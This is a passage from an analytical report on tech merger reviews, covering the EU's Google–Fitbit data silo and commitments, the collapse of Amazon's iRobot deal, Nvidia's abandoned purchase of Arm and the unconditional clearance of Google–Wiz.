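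With driving data, most of the harm seemed likely to come from rivals losing the chance to get it. But the Commission found no evidence that Fitbit had planned to offer its data to other advertising companies, so the harm in this case had to come from Google's own gain. That gain could still be significant, since heart rate and sleep are a new kind of information for an advertising business. Google might also use what it learned from Fitbit users to make guesses about people who had never worn a Fitbit.

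#### Health services and access to the data

The Commission was not worried about the same data in digital health, which includes services such as patient monitoring and company wellness programmes. This was because other makers of wearables collected similar amounts and types of data, and health companies, unlike advertisers, could get it from them. The Commission also cited Halo, a health service and wristband that Amazon had launched in August 2020, as a sign of new competition, but Amazon closed Halo in 2023.

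Health apps needed Fitbit to reach Fitbit's users. If a user agreed, an app such as Strava could collect that person's data free of charge through Fitbit's web API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software request data from Fitbit's. Many start-ups relied on the API.

Google would be able to close this channel, and several companies told the Commission that Google might want to. One argued that Google was paying a large premium for Fitbit while offering not to use its data for advertising, so it must expect large profits from something else. The Commission concluded only that it could not exclude foreclosure, which is a fairly low standard for imposing a ten-year remedy.

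#### Watches that depend on Android

A smartwatch needs a phone to show messages and take calls, and Google controls Android, the operating system on most phones other than Apple's. Google could reserve the best connections to Android phones for Fitbit and let other watches work less well. This would threaten manufacturers that together supplied about half the market for wrist-worn devices.

Google submitted a calculation to show that this would not be profitable. Some owners of other watches would switch to Fitbit, but others would leave Android for an iPhone. The Commission redacted the real figures, but suppose each new Fitbit customer earns Google $50 and each lost Android user costs it $200. Google then breaks even if one user leaves for every four who switch. If 100 users switch, Google gains $1,000 if 20 others leave and loses $1,000 if 30 leave.

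The Commission thought Google had undervalued the new Fitbit customers, partly because it counted only one round of repeat purchases. It also expected few people to leave Android, since iPhones are expensive and users might blame the watch for any fault. The Commission judged that Google would probably have an incentive to make rival watches work less well with Android, even though Google depended on other companies to make Android phones and had not favoured its own wireless headphones in this way.

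### What Google promised

By August 2020 Google had offered to keep Fitbit's data in a silo, but the Commission called the offer "insufficient", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Commission to probe Google's Fitbit deal* (2020). The final commitments, which date from November, apply to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the UK.

#### The data silo and the advertising ban

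Google may not use these users' body measurements, or the locations recorded during their exercise, for any advertising, including ads on YouTube and in search results. The ban covers information that users type in as well as sensor readings, and it extends to any consumer watch Google makes, whatever the brand.

To enforce the ban, Google must keep the data in a restricted store that its advertising systems cannot reach. Employees need documented approval to open it, and Google must log each time they do. Other Google services can use the data only under controls that keep it out of advertising. Google also must not send the data to another company and then take it back for advertising.

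Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* describes the Fitbit data silo as the first that the Commission had accepted. Dubus and Legros list Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp as an earlier example, but the Commission approved that deal in 2014 without conditions.

The silo separates the data only from Google's advertising. Approved staff may use the data for research and product development, which presumably includes training AI models.

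Some companies warned the Commission about "algorithm contamination", in which a system outside advertising could learn from the health data and its output could then affect which advertisements people see. For example, YouTube might use the data to recommend a video, and that choice might influence the advertisement beside it. Google said the effect would be tiny and that preventing it would be burdensome and prone to error. The Commission agreed, but it redacted the estimate of the effect, so outsiders cannot check it. This is probably the most important gap in the remedy for AI companies, because a trained model can retain what it learned from data that its users cannot open.

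#### User choice

Google must let European users refuse to share their body data with its other services, such as Search, Maps, Assistant and YouTube. The Commission expected this to reduce contamination too, since the data of people who refuse would not reach those services. How much it helps depends on how many people refuse. People who agree may get a more useful app, and they have little reason to think about the effect on Google's competitors.

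#### Open access for health apps

Google must keep the web API free for health apps, as long as the user consents and the app follows Google's privacy and security rules. It first offered to do this for five years and only for European users' data. After complaints, it extended the promise to ten years and to users worldwide.

To keep the free data from becoming outdated, Google must add a new type of measurement to it once Google offers that measurement to its own users and at least three of the five largest other wearable makers share it with developers for free. In 2020 those five were Apple, Xiaomi, Huawei, Samsung and Garmin.

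The Commission reasoned that an independent Fitbit would have followed its competitors in much the same way. As a result, app developers gain nothing when Google is the first to offer a new measurement. The promise also does not cover data that users can see only through a paid service, so Google could offer its most valuable measurements only by subscription.

#### Equal access to Android

Watches from other companies must be able to use Android's core functions on the same terms as Google's own watches. These include connecting by Bluetooth, showing notifications, answering calls and using the phone's camera or location. Google must also let watchmakers use any function that it generally opens to Android app developers, which should cover functions devised after 2020.

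Google may still develop features that work only on its own watches if they do not interfere with the functions that others use. Competitors can therefore count on a working connection, but may not be able to match every feature of a Google watch.

#### Duration and monitoring

The commitments last until December 2030. The Commission can extend the data silo and the advertising ban by up to ten years, but not the commitments on user choice, access for health apps or Android. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2020), a press release on the decision, attributes the possible extension to Google's "entrenched position" in online advertising.

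An independent trustee audits Google's compliance twice a year and reports to the Commission. Google pays the trustee, but the Commission must approve the appointment. The trustee can inspect Google's records and systems and must bring in a technical expert. App developers and watchmakers who believe Google has broken its promises to them can use a fast-track dispute procedure.

If Google fails to meet one of the central conditions, the approval no longer applies. The Commission can also impose fines. Separating two companies years after a merger is difficult, so fines are probably the more credible threat.

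National officials, who advise the Commission before it decides such cases, had more doubts about the remedy than about the concerns. According to the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2020), all 15 participating countries agreed with the three concerns, but only 11 supported approval. Three voted against it and one abstained.

### The American and Australian reviews

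Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021 without clearance from the American or Australian authorities. Linklaters notes that the waiting period Google had agreed with the US Department of Justice had reportedly expired. The department said at the time that it was still investigating, but is not known to have challenged the deal.

Australia's competition authority rejected similar promises from Google in December 2020 because it doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce them effectively in Australia over such a long period. When Google closed the deal anyway, the authority continued its review as an investigation of a completed merger. It is not known to have taken Google to court over Fitbit. Neither authority published a ruling as detailed as the Commission's, so there is no comparable official assessment of whether the health data would have strengthened Google's advertising.

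### The dispute over the remedy

Before the decision, BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, called the merger a test case for how the Commission handles large accumulations of data. It warned that Google could use Fitbit's data to hold back innovation in health and wearables as well as in advertising. Privacy International, a campaign group, collected more than 2,500 signatures for a petition to block the deal. The day after the approval, BEUC said in *Google's Fitbit takeover* (2020) that the final remedy was better than Google's first offer but still too weak to protect competition in wearables and digital health.

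Some economists also thought the Commission had concentrated too much on advertising. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, and colleagues argued in *Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers* (2020) that Google could profit from the data in health markets, which an advertising ban would not prevent. Pierre Régibeau, the Commission's chief economist at the time of the decision, publicly defended the approval in 2021.

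The Commission and the critics disagree partly about how early an authority should act. The Commission noted that even the companies most worried about digital health could not name a specific market where the harm would occur, or explain how it would occur. The critics could reply that nobody can do this for an industry that barely exists, and that by the time the harm is visible it may be too late to prevent. But an authority that accepts this reply could block almost any purchase of data by a large platform.

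In *Google/Fitbit*, the competition lawyer Modrall (2021) argued more broadly that the Commission should have assessed Google's phones, operating systems, app store, advertising and health services together, as an "ecosystem". A watch might give Google little extra power in any one of these markets but still make users less likely to leave the ecosystem. The Commission did examine some of these links, including the one between watches and Android, but only one at a time.

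#### What the companies could learn before merging

Dubus and Legros look at an earlier stage, when Google did not yet know how well Fitbit's data would work with its own systems. In their model, Fitbit can share part of its data with Google, usually for a payment, and Google can then analyse it. Google buys Fitbit if the data works well with its systems. Otherwise the two companies compete, and Fitbit is worse off because Google has learned from its data.

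When the companies share data first, their expected joint profit is:

expected profit = (1 − α) × M + α × C(s) − K(s)

The probability of a poor fit is α, and M is the profit from a merger with a good fit. C(s) is Google and Fitbit's combined earnings if they compete after Fitbit has shared a fraction s of its data. K(s) is the cost of the analysis, which falls as Google sees more data.

Suppose the companies would earn 100 in total without merging or sharing data. A merger is equally likely to earn 130, if the fit is good, or 80, if it is poor, so merging without a test earns 105 on average. The companies could instead share data first to test the fit, and merge only if it is good. If the test costs 3 and sharing data reduces their total profit from competing to 96, this earns 110 on average. These numbers are illustrative, but in the model the right amount of sharing is always at least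 as profitable as an untested merger.

Shared data makes Google a stronger competitor, so consumers gain more if the companies stay separate, and a competition authority has more reason to block the merger. Companies that expect this may share less data or none. In some cases, consumers then do worse than they would without merger control. Dubus and Legros therefore recommend combining merger control with compulsory data sharing.

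In the model, a silo also makes merging less profitable, which may deter the companies from doing so. If they still plan to merge, they have a reason to share more data beforehand, because Google can keep using what it has already received. An authority that imposes a silo should therefore ask what data the buyer obtained before the deal.

As evidence, Dubus and Legros point out that Fitbit began moving some of its data to Google's cloud service in 2018, in stages and with the option to reverse the process. This fits the model but does not establish that Google used the data to decide whether to buy Fitbit. Moving gradually also reduced the risk of outages.

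### What happened to Fitbit

There is little public evidence on whether Google has kept its commitments. The trustee's reports go to the Commission, and the commitments do not require anyone to publish them. The Commission is not known to have found a breach. If the data silo has worked, no one has been able to observe how much the health data would have helped Google's advertising.

Google launched the Pixel Watch in 2022 with Fitbit's health tracking built in. Press reports from 2024 and 2025, cited by Dubus and Legros, describe Google removing prominent features from Fitbit products while keeping them on Pixel devices.

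Dubus and Legros suggest that the silo may be partly responsible. They believe it covers data from Fitbit devices but not from the Pixel Watch, which would give Google a reason to steer customers to the Pixel. But the commitments expressly cover consumer watches Google makes under any brand, so this explanation is probably wrong. Google may simply not have wanted to maintain two competing ranges of watches.

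Fitbit's data still has value even though the brand has declined. Google has been moving Fitbit's users to Google accounts, and the commitments require the restrictions to keep applying to their data after the move. The purchase also gave Google the technology to collect the same kind of data from its own watches, which may matter more in the long run than Fitbit's old records.

### Amazon and iRobot

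Amazon agreed on 5 August 2022 to buy iRobot, which makes Roomba robot vacuums, for about $1.7 billion. Many Roombas build a floor plan of the home as they clean, and some use a camera to recognise objects. Privacy campaigners and some American politicians feared that Amazon would combine this data with what it already knew about people from their shopping and from Alexa, its voice assistant.

The maps probably would not have given Amazon a lead in any market. A floor plan might help Amazon recommend a sofa, but a customer's searches and past purchases probably reveal much more. The maps might be more useful for developing other household robots, but many competing vacuum cleaners made similar maps, so Amazon would not have been the only company with such data.

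#### What the authorities objected to

When the Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023, it said that information about iRobot's users might strengthen Amazon's position as an online marketplace. In its formal objections in November 2023, it dropped this point and concentrated on foreclosure.

Amazon's store was an important sales channel for robot vacuum cleaners in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The Commission thought Amazon could remove iRobot's competitors from the store, rank them lower in search results, charge them more for advertising or withhold labels such as "Works With Alexa". It also thought Amazon might profit from these steps, none of which required maps of customers' homes.

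The UK's CMA had cleared the deal in June 2023 after a first-phase review. It found that iRobot had only a modest position in the UK and already faced several significant rivals. It also thought Amazon would gain too little from disadvantaging those rivals in its store. The two authorities considered the same kind of foreclosure but disagreed about Amazon's incentive, perhaps partly because they examined different markets.

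In the United States, the FTC never went to court. After the companies abandoned the deal, it said its investigation had raised significant concerns about Amazon's ability and incentive to favour its own products. It also mentioned effects on innovation, barriers to entry and consumer privacy. The FTC's statement therefore addressed the public's worry about data more directly than the Commission's formal objections did, but the FTC did not publish its evidence.

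Amazon and iRobot abandoned the deal on 29 January 2024, before the Commission made a final decision. Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles" and said it would pay iRobot the termination fee of $94 million, according to WBUR (2025).

#### Insolvency and sale

iRobot announced on the same day that it would cut about 31% of its staff. In March 2025 it warned that it might not survive, and in December it filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure under which a company can restructure its debts while it keeps operating.

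The buyer was Picea, a Chinese company that was iRobot's main manufacturer and its lender. Picea exchanged about $190 million of loans for ownership, according to ElevenFlo, a website that follows bankruptcy cases. iRobot (2026) announced on 23 January that Picea owned the whole company. The court closed the case on 25 February, according to Stretto, the firm that handled the claims.

Information about the inside of people's homes therefore went with the company to a Chinese owner instead of to Amazon. iRobot set up a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect US customers' data, with an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer. The subsidiary resembles Google's data silo, but it was part of iRobot's restructuring plan and is meant to keep a foreign owner away from the data, not to remedy harm to competition.

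#### Did the opposition destroy a viable company?

The Robot Report quotes a critic who said that regulatory opposition had removed "the most viable path" for iRobot to grow and compete globally. There is a reasonable case for this view. Amazon had examined the company and was willing to pay $1.7 billion for it. Amazon could have covered years of losses, as it did at Zoox, and sold Roombas alongside its other home devices.

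The long review probably also harmed iRobot. For almost 18 months, the company could not easily look for another buyer or change its strategy. It borrowed $200 million in July 2023 to keep going, and Amazon then cut its offer from $61 to $51.75 a share because of the new debt. Picea later took over the loan and through it gained ownership of iRobot. The uncertainty may also have put off employees and retailers, as similar uncertainty perhaps did Autotalks' customers.

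The case that iRobot was already failing starts with its sales, which had fallen by 30% in the second quarter of 2022, before the deal was announced. Its full-year results show a steady decline:

| Year | Revenue | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,565 million | |
| 2022 | $1,183 million | −24% |
| 2023 | $891 million | −25% |
| 2024 | $682 million | −23% |

iRobot's decline did not speed up during the merger review or after January 2024, which suggests that the failed merger was not the main cause. Chinese competitors such as Roborock and Ecovacs were selling robots that could also mop, often with lidar navigation, while iRobot was slow to offer mopping or lidar. Neato, another American maker of robot vacuums, had no pending merger with a platform, and its German owner closed it in 2023.

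The figures are inconclusive, however. Sales in 2022 suffered because many people had already bought household goods during the pandemic and retailers were reducing their stocks. Without the merger, iRobot might have recovered in 2023. The American company SharkNinja continued to do well with robot vacuums among its many products, so failure was not inevitable for a Western brand.

The more likely explanation is that iRobot was in serious trouble before any authority intervened, and that the review and the deal's collapse left it with less time and more debt. Even if iRobot was not viable alone, it could have survived under Amazon. But its survival would not by itself have shown that the merger was good for competition. If Amazon had kept iRobot alive by hiding better vacuum cleaners from Amazon's customers, the Commission's objection would have been correct.

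Better evidence could separate the two explanations. Monthly sales by country, compared with those of similar brands, would show whether iRobot lost ground faster after the announcement. Records of delayed products, departing engineers and requests that Amazon refused would show how much the pending deal constrained iRobot. It would also help to know whether anyone else had wanted to buy iRobot in 2022, and at what price. The most useful document would probably be iRobot's cash forecast from just before the deal, showing how long its managers thought it could last without Amazon.

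## Nvidia–Arm and Google–Wiz: access to rivals' confidential information

When the European Commission reviewed Google's purchase of Fitbit, it asked whether Google would gain confidential information about apps that connect to Fitbit's devices, and found no concern. The same question caused far more trouble for Nvidia, the American chipmaker, which abandoned its attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm in February 2022. Arm's customers included Nvidia's rivals, and they routinely told Arm about chips they had not yet released.

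Google's purchase of Wiz raised a similar worry. Wiz sells security software that inspects customers' systems on several clouds, including those of Google's rivals Amazon and Microsoft. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions in February 2026.

### What Arm licenses and why chip designers tell it their plans

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, for $40 billion. The price depended partly on the value of Nvidia's shares, which rose so much that the deal was worth more than $50 billion by December 2021.

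Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a device's software, but did not make or sell chips itself. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), their legal reply to the FTC, describes two kinds of licence. An implementation licence gives the customer a finished CPU design to build into its own chip. An architectural licence lets the customer design its own CPU around Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that the processor can carry out. Programmers have to rework software written for one instruction set before it will run on another, so a chip company that leaves Arm may lose much of the software that runs on its products.

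Many customers paid Arm an upfront fee and a royalty on each product they shipped, so Arm earned more when any of them sold more. It had no chips of its own to favour. According to the FTC, people in the industry called it the "Switzerland" of semiconductors.

Arm's neutrality made it safe for customers to ask for help. A company that designs a driver-assistance chip has to make Arm's CPU work with its own circuits for cameras and AI. If a prototype keeps failing, Arm's engineers may need to see part of the design to find out why. The company may also want a new feature in Arm's next processor, and asking for it can reveal what the company plans to sell several years later.

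Nvidia was also one of these customers. If it bought Arm, its competitors would be describing their problems and plans to a company Nvidia owned.

### The three markets in the FTC's complaint

On 2 December 2021 the FTC voted 4–0 to challenge the deal in its own administrative court. It did not also ask a federal judge for an injunction. Reviews in other countries were already preventing the companies from closing the deal, so the FTC could use its slower administrative procedure, according to *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm*, a commentary by the lawyers Rancour and Sunshine.

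The FTC expected harm in three worldwide markets where Nvidia competed with other companies that used Arm's technology.

The first was processors for high-level driver assistance systems, which can change lanes, stay in a lane, join and leave a highway, and prevent collisions. Nellis and Bartz report in *U.S. says Nvidia-Arm deal harms market for networking, self-driving car chips* that companies from Intel to Tesla relied mainly on Arm for these chips. The FTC said that Nvidia competed closely with these companies for major contracts. A carmaker chooses a processor years before the car goes on sale and then builds its software around it, so a supplier that loses a contract may wait years for another chance. Advance knowledge of a rival's next chip would therefore be particularly useful.

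The other two markets were in data centres. DPU SmartNICs are networking chips that take over security and traffic handling from a server's main processor. Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies were fairly new in 2021, when those companies were looking for lower-power processors they could adapt to their own needs.

In all three markets, the FTC alleged ordinary foreclosure as well as access to rivals' confidential information. It thought the extra chip sales would probably earn Nvidia more than neutral licensing. This is plausible because Arm was much smaller than Nvidia. Its revenue was $1.98 billion in the year to March 2021, about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in its own financial year. Nvidia could also have kept some of Arm's revenue by disadvantaging only a few close competitors and still collecting royalties from everyone else.

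Rancour and Sunshine point out that the public complaint did not give Nvidia's share of any of the three markets. The complaint relied heavily on how much Nvidia's rivals needed Arm.

### How a loss of trust could reduce innovation

The FTC's argument about confidential information had two parts. The simpler was that Nvidia might use what it learned from Arm's customers to adjust its own plans, for example by releasing a chip earlier when a competitor was about to launch a similar one.

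The more unusual concern was that customers who expected Nvidia to see their plans would tell Arm less. Arm's engineers would then find faults more slowly and know less about what future chips needed. Products from this cooperation would arrive late or not at all.

Customers' fear that Nvidia might misuse their information is enough to cause this harm, even if Nvidia never does. Suppose Arm's help on a project is worth $30 million to a chip designer, which would lose $200 million if Nvidia learned the details. The designer can expect to gain from asking for help only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 15%. If the help were worth $4 million and required sharing the same details, the chance would have to be below 2%. These numbers are made up, but the example suggests that customers would first stop sharing the information that brings them the least immediate benefit, such as early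 ideas for features that Arm might offer in five years.

This argument is in some tension with the FTC's claim that Arm's customers had no good alternative, because companies that cannot leave a supplier may also have to keep confiding in it. But they could still share less, by describing a fault without explaining what the chip is for, or by asking for a feature a year later than they otherwise would. Innovation could slow as a result, even if no customer left.

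The European Commission (2021) opened an in-depth review that October and planned to examine the same possibility. Some of the complaints came from Nvidia's competitors, who had an obvious interest in stopping the deal. But their statements are better evidence than usual on this point, because the theory is about what those companies would do. An authority would still want to see internal documents written before anyone was trying to influence a regulator.

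The FTC was also concerned that, under Nvidia's ownership, Arm might drop innovations that threatened Nvidia's business, even if Nvidia never saw rivals' secrets. Arm could, for instance, decide not to improve the AI functions of its CPUs if doing so would reduce customers' need for Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm replied that the FTC had misunderstood why Nvidia wanted Arm. GPUs work alongside CPUs, so Nvidia would sell more of them if more companies made good CPUs for data centres. According to Nellis and Bartz, Nvidia argued that x86, the instruction set used by Intel and AMD, had 97.4% of the data-centre server market. Arm could challenge it only if many companies made Arm-based chips and many programmers wrote software for them, so cutting off those chipmakers would defeat the purpose of the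 acquisition.

This argument is reasonable for data-centre CPUs, where Nvidia was still developing its own product. It has little bearing on driver assistance, where Nvidia already sold a competing chip and x86 was not in use. Nvidia could gain from helping Arm's customers compete with Intel in data centres while holding them back in driver assistance.

The companies also said that customers had alternatives, above all RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use free of charge. Nvidia's own SmartNIC used RISC-V for one of its main processors. The CMA (2021) found, however, that RISC-V and other alternatives put only weak pressure on Arm in data centres, that changing supplier was difficult, and that makers of driver-assistance chips had no credible alternative to Arm. Arm's share of CPU designs for SmartNICs had long been nearly 100%. MIPS, an older option with some automotive customers,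 was becoming less useful because its owner had announced that it would stop developing new versions.

The companies said that the FTC had exaggerated how much confidential information customers shared with Arm. They said customers shared it only "sometimes, on a voluntary basis", and could ask for confidentiality terms in their licences. This does not really answer the argument about trust, because customers who share voluntarily can stop if they no longer trust Arm.

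Nvidia had publicly promised to preserve Arm's "open licensing model" (Fortune, 2021). Its formal offer to the authorities was more detailed, and each promise in it responded to a specific concern.

| Worry | What Nvidia offered | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sees rivals' plans | A separate Arm Licensing Company, behind a firewall, would deal with customers and give Nvidia only anonymous or combined information | If only a few companies design a type of chip, Nvidia might guess whose information it is |
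| Nvidia refuses licences or overcharges | Licences for all companies on non-discriminatory terms | Every chip is different, so it is hard to tell whether two licences are equally good |
| Nvidia gets new designs first | Access for customers at substantially the same time as Nvidia's designers | Nvidia would still decide what Arm worked on next |
| Rivals get worse help | Technical support at the existing level | Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard an engineer tried |
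| Rivals lose their influence on future designs | Continued places on Arm's technical advisory board | The board can advise Nvidia but not overrule it |

The companies argued that customers would be better off than before, because Arm did not give every customer the same designs at the same time or on the same terms. This is a fair point about Arm's neutrality, but an independent Arm had little reason to use such differences to help one chipmaker beat the others, whereas Nvidia would have had a reason to do so.

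#### Why the authorities were not satisfied

The FTC did not publicly explain why these promises were inadequate, and the companies complained that its lawsuit did not even mention them. TechYes (2021) cites a report that the separate licensing company did not satisfy regulators because Nvidia would still control the development of Arm's new products.

Customers tell Arm about their plans partly so that its designers can make the next processor suit them. If the firewall kept those details from the designers, customers would lose much of the benefit of sharing them. If it let the details through, they would reach engineers at a company that Nvidia owned and whose priorities Nvidia set.

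The CMA, which received an earlier version of the offer, published the fullest reasons for rejecting it. It thought nobody could write the promises clearly enough to cover such complex and changing contracts, that Nvidia might find ways around them, and that they would be difficult to monitor. But at that first stage the CMA accepts only a "clear-cut" solution, so its rejection does not rule out that a firewall could have worked. The European Commission also judged Nvidia's first offer, made in October 2021, insufficient.

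The competition lawyer Herbert Hovenkamp told Nellis and Bartz that "the agencies rightfully hate firewalls". Yet the Commission had accepted a data silo for Google's purchase of Fitbit less than a year earlier. The difference may be partly practical, since Google can log each time an employee opens a database of heart rates, but Nvidia could not log whether an engineer remembers a rival's launch date in a meeting about Nvidia's own chips.

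### No court decided the case

Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, six months before the administrative trial was due to begin, and the FTC then dismissed its complaint. The CMA cancelled its in-depth investigation on 8 February, according to its *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* page, and the European Commission never reached a decision either. Nvidia had set aside $1.25 billion that it would lose if regulators did not approve the deal.

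Nobody ever tested the FTC's evidence that customers would share less information with Arm, or Nvidia's evidence that they would not. It is unclear how much this issue contributed to the outcome. Every finding of harm in the CMA's published summary was about foreclosure, in products from data-centre CPUs to games consoles. Confidential information came up only in the summary's description of Nvidia's offer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Commission was also worried about chips for personal computers. The deal would probably have been in serious trouble even if Arm had held no confidential information from its customers.

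A later forecast did not support Nvidia's claim that Arm needed its help. In December 2021 the companies told the FTC that Arm faced "significant challenges" in finding ways to grow. ITPro's *Nvidia warns rivals are exploiting uncertainty surrounding Arm's future* reports a similar argument to the CMA, that if Arm could beat x86 alone, its share of data centres and PCs would not still be in the low single digits. But in February 2022, when SoftBank and Arm were planning to take Arm public instead, they forecast "record revenues and record profits" for the year, according to the FTC.

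Arm listed on the Nasdaq in September 2023, and SoftBank kept about 90% of the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all designed Arm-based CPUs for their data centres, and Nvidia sells one too, under licence. Keeping Nvidia out did not guarantee that Arm's owner would stay neutral. In 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which designs Arm-based server chips. Ampere is a much smaller competitor than Nvidia, but Arm's other customers again had to consider who might learn their plans.

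### What Wiz can see on rival clouds

Google announced in March 2025 that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion. Wiz was five years old and had grown quickly because most large businesses use more than one cloud and its software shows the security of all of them on one screen.

This kind of software needs wide access to find weaknesses, so customers usually give it permission to read their cloud accounts. It then lists the customer's machines, databases and AI services, checks who can reach them, and scans copies of their disks for outdated programs, exposed passwords and unprotected personal data. It can therefore reveal a lot about how a company uses Amazon's cloud, but it normally reveals much less about Amazon's own business, such as its future prices or the design of its next chip.

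A cloud provider could still use the information about customers. Suppose Wiz's software shows that a retailer on Amazon's cloud has doubled its number of machines and is struggling with an old database. Google's sales team could then offer a well-timed discount on a replacement. The discount might benefit the retailer and could increase competition by helping a smaller cloud provider win business from a larger one. But the information could also reduce competition if Google learned from it how small a discount it needed to offer.

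Some of Wiz's customers may compete directly with Google, for example by developing AI models. Their use of computing services might hint at their plans, much as Anthropic's use of SpaceX's data centres might. Contracts and Google's controls may well stop Google from exploiting this information, but customers have to trust those safeguards, as Arm's customers would have had to trust Nvidia's firewall.

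### How the American and European reviews ended

The purchase passed its American antitrust review in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The main public reasoning on the deal is the Commission's.

Despite the price, Wiz's sales were too small for the deal to meet the EU's turnover thresholds. Google asked the European Commission to review it once for the whole EU, which it could do because Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden could each have reviewed the deal under national law. None of the member states objected. The Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026) announced the approval on 10 February 2026, five weeks after the formal notification and without an in-depth investigation.

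The Commission considered whether Google could weaken competitors by bundling Wiz with its existing products or by stopping Wiz from working with other clouds. It found that customers could switch to several credible competitors in either case. It also noted that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure.

It then asked whether Google would gain access to commercially sensitive data about rival clouds that connect to Wiz. After consulting customers and competitors, it concluded that the data was not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally get it too.

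Unlike an independent security company, Google can use what it sees on Amazon's cloud to sell its own cloud services, which weakens the point about other security companies. Still, Google would not be the only cloud provider in this position. Microsoft sells security software that also covers Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Google already offered some security services to users of other clouds before it bought Wiz.

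The announcement does not describe the data or indicate whether the Commission considered how Google might use information about individual customers, rather than about rival cloud providers. Outsiders therefore cannot check how broad the finding is.

Google completed the purchase on 11 March 2026. Google (2026) said that Wiz would keep its brand and its commitment to customers on all clouds. Google has a commercial reason to keep this promise, but the Commission cannot enforce it as a merger remedy because the approval was unconditional.

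### "Google's hidden empire" and the case against the deal

*Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025), the most detailed public criticism, appeared three months before the clearance. It uses a count of Google's investments and case studies of the company's earlier mergers to argue that authorities should block the Wiz deal.

The counts come from PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals, and cover acquisitions and investments by Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, including those made through subsidiaries. Over about 15 years, Google made 5,899 investments, Microsoft 2,246, Amazon 1,096, Meta 267 and Apple 48. Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024, while its investments peaked at 743 in 2022 and then stayed above 600 a year.

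The data shows that Google deals with far more start-ups than its peers, and that authorities that look only at acquisitions miss most of this activity. But "empire" is a misleading word for it. Google for Startups, a support programme, accounted for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024, and many of the companies in it gave Google no shares and might have received only advice or free use of Google's cloud. If the same percentage applies to the whole count, removing the programme leaves about 2,500 investments, not much more than Microsoft's total including its own start-up programmes. Blankertz and colleagues also count deals without measuring their value or how much influence each gave Google.

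Their main historical example is DoubleClick, an advertising-technology company that Google agreed to buy in 2007. The FTC and the European Commission approved the deal without conditions. The Commission thought Google would probably have no incentive to use DoubleClick to shut out competitors. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology over rivals'.

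Blankertz and colleagues blame the branch of economics that authorities use to analyse such mergers. They say it sets so many conditions for harm that authorities almost never find a vertical merger harmful. They cite an article by FTC economists on the DoubleClick case, which sets out five conditions for a company to extend its power profitably from one market into another. For example, the company must already have substantial power in the first market and be able to tie the two products together in a way that is costly to undo.

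DoubleClick is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts about Google, but it is a weaker guide to Wiz because Google was already strong in search advertising when it bought DoubleClick. By the estimates Blankertz and colleagues give, Google had only 11–12% of cloud spending in 2024, against 30–32% for Amazon and 21–23% for Microsoft. They reply that Google is growing faster, but their own revenue figures suggest that its share rose only from about 11% to 13% between 2022 and 2024, and those figures include some sales outside cloud infrastructure.

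Blankertz and colleagues warn that Google could end Wiz's neutrality, but doing so would lose Google Wiz subscriptions and gain it few cloud customers. If Wiz worked badly on Amazon's cloud, a customer there could replace Wiz or move all its systems to Google's cloud, and replacing a security product is usually much cheaper. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor they quote, expected Google to keep Wiz neutral because Wiz lets Google earn money from customers of other clouds. Blankertz and colleagues recommend that authorities rely more on companies' accounts and financial plans, but they do not estimate what Google would gain or lose by ending Wiz's neutrality.

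Blankertz and colleagues have a stronger argument about information. They argue that Wiz would give Google a lasting presence inside other companies' systems and data very different from what its search engine collects. The Commission's published answer about rival cloud providers does not fully address this, because most of the data belongs to the customers. However, Blankertz and colleagues do not identify a market in which the data would help Google weaken competition, or explain how Google would get around the customers' contracts.

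SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, objected on different grounds, arguing that Europe's smaller cloud providers would lose one of the few independent security companies that worked equally well with everyone. The Commission found that several credible competitors remained. This answers SOMO's objection better than it answers the worry about customers' data, at least if those competitors support small clouds as well as Wiz did.

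Blankertz and colleagues predicted that political pressure would discourage authorities on both sides of the Atlantic from opposing the Google–Wiz deal. The clearances fit that prediction, but authorities would also be expected to clear a deal that did little harm.

### Why the worry was more serious for Arm

Wiz's founders had called their company the "Switzerland of cloud security", much as people in the chip industry described Arm. Both Google and Nvidia wanted to buy a neutral supplier that had access to information from their competitors, but the facts of the two cases were very different.

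| | Nvidia–Arm | Google–Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the target | Market power in every area where the CMA found harm | One of several credible suppliers |
| What leaving involves | A new chip design and often reworked software | Connecting a different security product |
| Information at issue | Plans and designs for chips that rivals have not released | Details of systems that customers already run on rival clouds |
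| Others with similar access | Few or none | Other security companies |
| Position of the buyer | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs, and a direct rival of some customers | Third in cloud infrastructure |

The availability of alternatives probably mattered most, because it determines who is harmed when customers stop trusting the target. A company that does not want Google to see its systems can buy from another security firm. Google loses money, but the customer still has good protection and competition may hardly change. Arm's customers would often have had to keep using its designs even if they did not trust Nvidia, and they would have gotten less out of them. Their chips would have been worse as a result, which could have benefited Nvidia.

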